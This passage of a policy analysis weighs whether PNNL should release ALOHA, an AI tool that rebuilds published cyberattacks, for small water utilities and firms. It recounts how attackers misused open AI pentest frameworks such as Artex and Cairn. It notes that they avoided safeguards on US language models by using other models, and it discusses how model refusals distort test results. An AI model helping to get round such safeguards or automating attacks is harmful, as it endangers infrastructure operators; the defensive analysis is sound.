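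Pham, a consultant at the Government Finance Officers Association, writes that few small utilities have dedicated IT staff or a cybersecurity budget, and that their operators fill several roles. In a survey by the American Water Works Association (AWWA), a quarter of small systems reported limited ability to put cybersecurity controls in place (AWWA, *Cybersecurity a top priority for utilities, report finds*, 2025).

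Water systems' spending on security also competes with the cost of meeting their legal duty to supply clean water. In *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, Hinchman (2026) told Congress on behalf of its auditors that water systems are short of staff and depend on old equipment that is hard to update. Staff at CISA's regional offices had told the auditors that many systems had not taken basic precautions, such as changing default passwords.

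If each of the 40,000 small systems ran one test like the bottling company's, the model would cost about $3 million in total. Even with cheap tokens, the work before repairs would take more than 2.2 million hours, equal to over 1,100 people working full-time for a year.

Getting a safe copy of the plant to test on would be another obstacle. PNNL had CELR's model plant, but a town with one treatment works has nothing similar. Reese, Gagnon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Increasing Robustness and Resilience of Water Delivery Infrastructure* that the country lacks a large-scale place to test water control systems. Idaho National Laboratory published their paper and runs a water test site that could benefit from funding for such testing, but small towns do lack a safe place to test.

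### The August 2026 warning

Small utilities have become a more urgent concern since PNNL announced ALOHA. In July 2026, attacks on water systems were reported in at least seven states, according to the Congressional Research Service. By the end of August, at least 12 states were responding to suspected Iranian attacks, according to Axios' *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems* (2026).

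On 19 August, the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned that attackers were using AI against Siemens S7 industrial controllers. Their warning, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), lists water and wastewater, manufacturing, energy, chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial facilities among the most targeted sectors, so the bottling company could also be a target. The agencies said that attackers were also targeting other makes of controller, and that AI greatly reduces the expertise and time needed to develop attack tools.

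The agencies called this an "active threat" but did not report widespread damage to plants. They judged that the attackers were probably studying their targets and preparing for later disruption, but did not say who was responsible. Starks (2026) reports in *AI-fueled attacks pose ‘active threat’ to water, other sectors, U.S. agencies warn* that, according to Siemens, the warning described no new flaws in its controllers and the company had not seen an increase in attacks.

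The agencies recommended responding by listing every controller, installing security updates, keeping controllers off the internet, restricting access and monitoring for unusual activity. Michael Garcia, a former CISA official, pointed out that they did not recommend using AI. A town whose pump controller can be reached from the open internet can discover that problem without emulating an attack, and should disconnect the controller first. Emulation becomes useful later, to test whether the town's new protections work together and whether anyone would notice an intruder.

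A newer CISA alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (30 November 2026), supports the same order of work. It concerns attackers who use language models to automate their attacks. CISA said this makes attacks faster and more numerous but does not change the techniques or the weaknesses involved, and it again recommended basic protections. It also said that attackers are trying a wider variety of routes, which gives organisations that already have the basics in place a reason to test more often. ALOHA could help most with that testing.

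### Free help that already exists

CISA offers water utilities free vulnerability scanning. The service cannot replay an attack, but a utility can use it without a copy of its network or any skill in emulation. WaterISAC (2023), the water sector's centre for sharing security information, reported that many participating utilities had far fewer weaknesses after the first few months. By July 2023, only 165 utilities had enrolled, out of about 168,000 drinking water and wastewater systems.

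The enrolment figure is more than three years old, and CISA has continued to promote the service. WaterISAC's *CISA Releases Vulnerability Scanning Testimonial Fact Sheet* (2026) describes a new leaflet in which utilities that use the service recommend it. Still, the early numbers suggest that being free is not enough for a tool to reach small utilities, and emulation would require much more of them than a scan does.

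Training can reach people who are not ready for either. Microsoft's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support* describes a pilot programme that taught utilities basic security. More than 90% of the 57 people who completed a feedback survey agreed that they understood the basics better. The survey measured what participants thought they had learned, not whether their utilities became harder to attack.

Project Watershed 250 comes closer to meeting the need for staff. The federal government launched this six-month pilot in Texas on 31 August 2026. It connects poorly resourced water utilities with security companies, which give them free tools and help with finding and fixing weaknesses. A programme like this could run ALOHA on a utility's behalf, so the operator would not have to learn emulation.

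Other federal help is less certain. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress has authorised a programme of technical help and grants for community water systems but has not specified any money for the programme's cybersecurity work. Hinchman reports that the government's 2027 budget request would cut spending on infrastructure assessments by about 42% and on CISA's work with outside organisations, including technical assistance, by about 65%.

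### Would cheaper rebuilding lead to more sharing?

Small utilities would need less expertise if others gave them attacks that were ready to run. PNNL attributes the lack of sharing to the cost of rebuilding attacks. The company that rebuilds one pays the whole cost, and others can then use it for free. Willis told IT Brew that "nobody shares TTPs in this industry" because of the expense. That is an exaggeration, since ATT&CK and MITRE's emulation plans are public, but his point applies better to runnable attacks that companies have paid to rebuild.

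If rebuilding the attack cost $75 instead of $30,000, the bottling company would give up less by sharing its version with other bottlers, but they would also need it less, because they could rebuild the attack from the same report for a similar price. A carefully checked version would be worth more to them, because someone using ALOHA still has to compare each step with the report. One skilled team could do that once for many organisations, though each would still have to adapt the attack to its own network.

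Companies also have reasons besides cost for secrecy. A rebuilt attack can contain details of the company's network, and the results show which defences failed. The Congressional Research Service raises a similar concern about proposals to make water utilities send their security assessments to a central body, since attackers could target the collection. Companies may also fear legal trouble. AWWA has urged Congress to renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which gives companies some legal protection when they share information about threats.

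The bottling company could avoid some of these risks by removing its addresses, account names and test results before sharing the attack. Other bottlers would then get the steps without learning the layout of its network. The company would still have to decide whom to trust with a working attack.

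## Who should have the tool, and how misuse is limited

PNNL has to decide whom to trust with a tool that produces working attacks. As of early December 2026, ALOHA is not publicly available, and searches found no released code and no decision to release any.

### What the developers have said about a release

Truong told SIGNAL Media that the team "would love to be able to open source" ALOHA, which would let anyone read, run, change and share the code. Willis said this was possible but that there were "a few roadblocks", and that PNNL's commercialisation office has to take the software through its own process. Truong said it takes a long time to prove that software is safe and secure enough to publish, and that developers sometimes don't get permission.

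SIGNAL Media's article is undated but draws on PNNL's release of 8 January 2026, so the interview probably took place early that year. The two men may have changed their plans since.

The article also mentions a federal policy that requires agencies to release at least 20% of their new custom-written code each year as open source. This gives agencies some reason to publish, but it doesn't determine whether ALOHA will be released. If the 20% applies to an agency's code as a whole, the Department of Energy could meet the requirement with software for designing batteries and keep every attack tool private.

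The researchers told SIGNAL Media that they were also integrating ALOHA's technology into other products and talking to partners in government and industry about how to share it. The bottling company might therefore use part of ALOHA inside a security product with a different name.

### The case for publishing it

Open release would put ALOHA within reach of small teams that can't afford professional emulation, and those teams may need it more than they used to. In *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*, Zorz (2026) reports an argument by Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems. Roth argues that skilled attackers used to be scarce, so they concentrated on valuable targets and everyone else faced only automated scans, but that AI agents are cheap enough to search even an obscure company's old web pages and forgotten programs closely. If Roth is right, the bottler can no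 longer count on attackers ignoring it because it is small. However, he recommends limiting what attackers can reach to what staff need for their work, and a company can do much of that without emulating an attack.

Publication would also let outsiders check PNNL's claims, for example by repeating the water plant test on another network. Because anyone can download Caldera, Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues and Choi and colleagues could build on it, and both groups published criticisms of it.

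Shared tests would be easier too. If two bottlers ran the same description through the same version of ALOHA and got different results, they could look for the cause in their networks without first having to rule out differences between their tools.

### What happened to Artex

The main argument against publishing is that attackers would get the same automation. This argument became much stronger in autumn 2026, when attackers began using several AI testing tools that their developers had published for defenders.

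The best-documented case is Artex, which a developer using the name Autumn-27 put on GitHub, a site for sharing code, in July 2026. According to Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), the developer intended it for authorised security testing. A user gives Artex a target and a goal, and AI agents divide the work and carry it out. By August, attackers were using it against banks, governments, manufacturers and energy companies, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026).

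The FBI links Artex to attacks on South Korean financial institutions in which intruders took personal information on about 67,000 people. It also links Artex to a break-in at a cloud backup service that gave attackers access to the systems of more than 2,250 customers. YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) describes attempted sign-ins at those customers' accounts, so attackers may have broken into fewer of them.

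Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* that the developer withdrew Artex on 8 October, about ten weeks after publishing it, and denied responsibility for the crimes. By then other people had made their own copies. Nine days later, a group that the security company CrowdStrike links to China began an espionage campaign with Artex. The group targeted more than 200 organisations in 14 countries and installed hidden access at about nine of them, according to Jones (2026) in *Agentic pen-testing tool employed in multiple espionage campaigns around the globe*.

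Withdrawing the code did little to stop its spread. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that 8,427 Artex control panels were visible on the internet between 1 June and 24 November, and that 7,596 of them (90%) first appeared after the developer had taken the code down. It adds that some belong to researchers and red teams, so this isn't a count of attackers. For *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’* (2026), Cox spoke to several people who were still offering Artex for anyone to download.

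The withdrawal also created a risk for honest users, who had to trust a stranger's copy. YAC News reports that one packaged version contained a backdoor that gave outsiders control of the computer running it. People downloaded that version about 9,000 times. Researchers found no public report that anyone had used the backdoor, but a company that installed the package to test its defences would have made itself easier to attack.

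### Cairn and CyberStrikeAI

Attackers have also misused Cairn, another open-source testing tool, which Artex's documentation cites as a design reference. Zorz (2026), in *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework*, describes an investigation by Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks. Chinese-speaking attackers used a modified copy of Cairn for 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September. They gained access or took data at 10 of the organisations. Unit 42 believes that one person or a small team ran all the operations.

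Arghire (2026) reported in October, in *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations*, that at least three groups had used Cairn.

The Chinese security company ThreatBook bought a third tool, CyberStrikeAI, in late September and withdrew the open-source version about two months later because attackers were abusing it. *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that GitHub users had already made more than 1,300 copies and that some remained available.

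CISA said on 30 November that it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving these tools at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure, which are the kinds of organisation that ALOHA's developers want to protect.

None of this shows how many of the attacks would have happened without Artex, since the groups behind them might have used another tool or written their own. But Cisco Talos judges that Artex's open release and the surviving copies "almost certainly" helped different groups adopt it. Attackers were using Artex within weeks of its release, which supports that judgement.

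### Would ALOHA add to the danger?

Supporters of releasing ALOHA can reply that capable attackers already have similar tools. PNNL's press release, reprinted in insideHPC's *PNNL Enlists GenAI for Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026), describes hackers as having "unfettered access" to advanced generative AI, and Willis points to the AI-assisted teams at the DEF CON finals.

Those finalists are among the best hackers in the world, so they are weak evidence about anyone else. The FBI is also worried about people with little expertise, who can use Artex to run complex attacks on several targets at once. Keeping ALOHA private might hinder these beginners, although it would do little to hinder an expert team.

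That reply was stronger in December than in January, when PNNL announced ALOHA, because beginners can now find copies of Artex. An open ALOHA would therefore add less to what they can already do. How much less depends on what ALOHA can do that Artex can't.

ALOHA reproduces an attack that somebody has described, whereas Artex and Cairn look for a way into a target. The gaps in published attack reports slow down copycats as well as defenders. If ALOHA fills those gaps in three hours, a criminal could read about another gang's successful attack and have a working version the same day. The criminal would still need a way into the victim's network. Caldera's library does not provide one, though ALOHA's own pre-built tools might.

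Before deciding, PNNL could measure the difference by giving ALOHA to one group of testers and Artex to another. Both groups would use the same language model and isolated network, and PNNL would compare how far each group got and how much skill that took. If ALOHA gave beginners no advantage, PNNL would have much less reason to keep it private.

The likely harm is more attacks rather than new kinds of attack. Unit 42 concluded that AI had increased the number of weaknesses the Cairn attackers exploited but not the complexity of their methods, and CISA takes the same view of such tools. That is some reassurance for organisations with good basic protections, but not for a town that still uses default passwords, because it is vulnerable to more attempts at familiar break-ins.

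For now, the evidence favours giving ALOHA to a limited group and widening access as PNNL learns more. PNNL can still publish the code later, but can't take it back once others have copied it. Waiting would delay help for small organisations that already face automated attacks, though few of them would be ready to use ALOHA straight away.

### Ways to share it without publishing everything

PNNL has several options between full secrecy and open release. It has not announced which, if any, it is considering.

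| Arrangement | What the bottling company would get | What limits misuse | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | A copy, with conditions on its use | The threat of legal action | Criminals ignore conditions |
| Vetted users | A copy, after a check on who is asking and why | The check, made before anyone gets the code | A user may leak the copy |
| Hosted access | An account on a system that PNNL or a partner runs | The operator can restrict targets and close accounts | The company must let an outside system reach its test machines |
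| Partial release | The main software without the attack tools | Missing parts | Skilled users may replace those parts |

A licence alone would do little to prevent misuse. CyberStrikeAI's public page told people to use it only on systems they owned or had permission to test, and attackers used it anyway. Charging money isn't a reliable barrier either, since the FBI lists a commercial version of Artex among the ways attackers can still get that tool. A licence could still be useful alongside a check on the buyer, because it would give PNNL grounds to act against a legitimate company that passed its copy on.

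Vetting works best when somebody already knows the applicants. PNNL could start with the infrastructure operators and government analysts who train at CELR, or with the security companies helping small water utilities through Project Watershed 250. The bottling company, which belongs to neither group, would have to prove that it is a real business, that the applicant works there, and that it owns the machines it wants to test. Checking one applicant this way would take little work, but checking thousands would take considerable staff time. If PNNL made the checks too strict, it would exclude the small teams it most wants to help.

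Hosted access gives the operator the most control because the code never leaves the operator's machines. The operator could limit each account to a list of approved test computers, record every run and stop any run that went wrong. It could also fix a fault in ALOHA for all users at once.

But a hosted tool needs a connection to the machines it attacks, and PNNL runs its tests offline to keep attacks contained. The bottler would have to open a narrow link to its copy of the network and make sure nothing else could pass through it. The operator would also hold a description of the bottler's network and a list of the attacks that worked, which would be valuable to an intruder.

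One precedent for partial release is Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues' Caldera planner, whose public code leaves out the sensitive attack actions. Outsiders can inspect how the planner makes decisions without receiving a ready-made set of attacks. Partial release may work less well for ALOHA, because a language model can write many of the missing actions.

PNNL could let a few independent testers use ALOHA under an agreement and publish their results, including the failure rate. This would give outsiders much of the benefit of checking the tool without PNNL releasing any of the software. The bottler still wouldn't have ALOHA, but it could tell whether the tool was worth waiting for.

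### Restrictions on the language model

Even if PNNL published everything, ALOHA would still need a language model, and the company that supplies the model has its own rules. Truong told IT Brew that models may someday refuse requests that lead to an attack, including approved ones. He said researchers would then have to work with the suppliers to do the research safely, or write better specifications.

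Suppliers have since tightened access to their strongest models. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, so that they could use it to secure their software (Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, June 2026). On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. The announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), describes safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

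OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives approved partners access to its cybersecurity models. One partner, the security company SpecterOps, announced in November that it would help organisations use OpenAI's models for authorised security testing and research into software flaws (SpecterOps, 2026). An organisation can therefore get help from a restricted model through a company that OpenAI has already approved. However, SpecterOps aims the service at large businesses, and a forty-person bottler that had to hire a specialist to reach the model would lose some of the savings expected from ALOHA.

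Checking the customer makes sense because the supplier often can't tell from the request alone whether a test is legitimate. The bottler's worker and a criminal might both ask for a way to copy passwords from a Windows computer. The difference is whether the computer's owner has agreed.

The pattern of requests may not show whether a customer is misusing the tool either. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), written for Anthropic, compared real misuse of AI with ATT&CK and questioned whether an attacker's skill or range of techniques is a good measure of risk. A legitimate run of ALOHA might use dozens of techniques in three hours, so a supplier that judged customers by range alone would probably find it suspicious.

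Restrictions by American suppliers also affect some attackers more than others. Artex can work with Claude and OpenAI's models, but the FBI says attackers mostly ran it with Chinese ones, especially DeepSeek's. It attributes this to the models' ability, low price and lack of visible safeguards. All 25 Cairn operations that Unit 42 investigated used models from DeepSeek or Zhipu, another Chinese company. Safeguards may have kept some attackers from using Claude, but those attackers had other models available. PNNL built ALOHA around Claude and would have to adapt it to use another model.

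### What this means for a company using ALOHA

The bottling company might need permission from PNNL to use ALOHA and from Anthropic to use a suitable version of Claude. PNNL has access through its partnership with Anthropic but has not said whether ALOHA's users would share any of it. The company may not be able to use Claude Sonnet 4, the model in the public demonstration, for long, since it is already gone from Anthropic's price list.

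Refusals would also affect the test results. If Claude declined to write 8 of the rebuilt attack's 100 steps, those steps would never reach the company's defences. The analyst should count them as faults in the test, not as steps the defences blocked, because a real attacker could avoid the refusals by using another model.

A partial refusal would be harder to notice, because ALOHA might substitute a milder action that Claude would write and still complete the attack. If a safeguard passed the request to a weaker model, the step might fail because that model lacked the skill. ALOHA's log would therefore need to record which model wrote each step and whether any model refused.

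The supplier can also change its rules between two tests. Suppose the bottler rebuilds an attack in March, repairs its file server, and rebuilds the attack in September. If Claude has begun refusing one of the steps by then, the repair will look more effective than it is. Rerunning the March attack from saved Caldera files would avoid this.

Running a model on the company's own computers would remove its dependence on an outside supplier and make it easier to keep the whole test offline. The company would need a model whose weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) are free to download, and computers powerful enough to run it. The attacks might also be weaker, since the best US model of this kind did far worse than the leading models in Frenos's planning tests. If an attack failed, the company would have to work out whether its defences were good or the attack was poor, whereas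 a criminal with a bad plan can move on to another victim.
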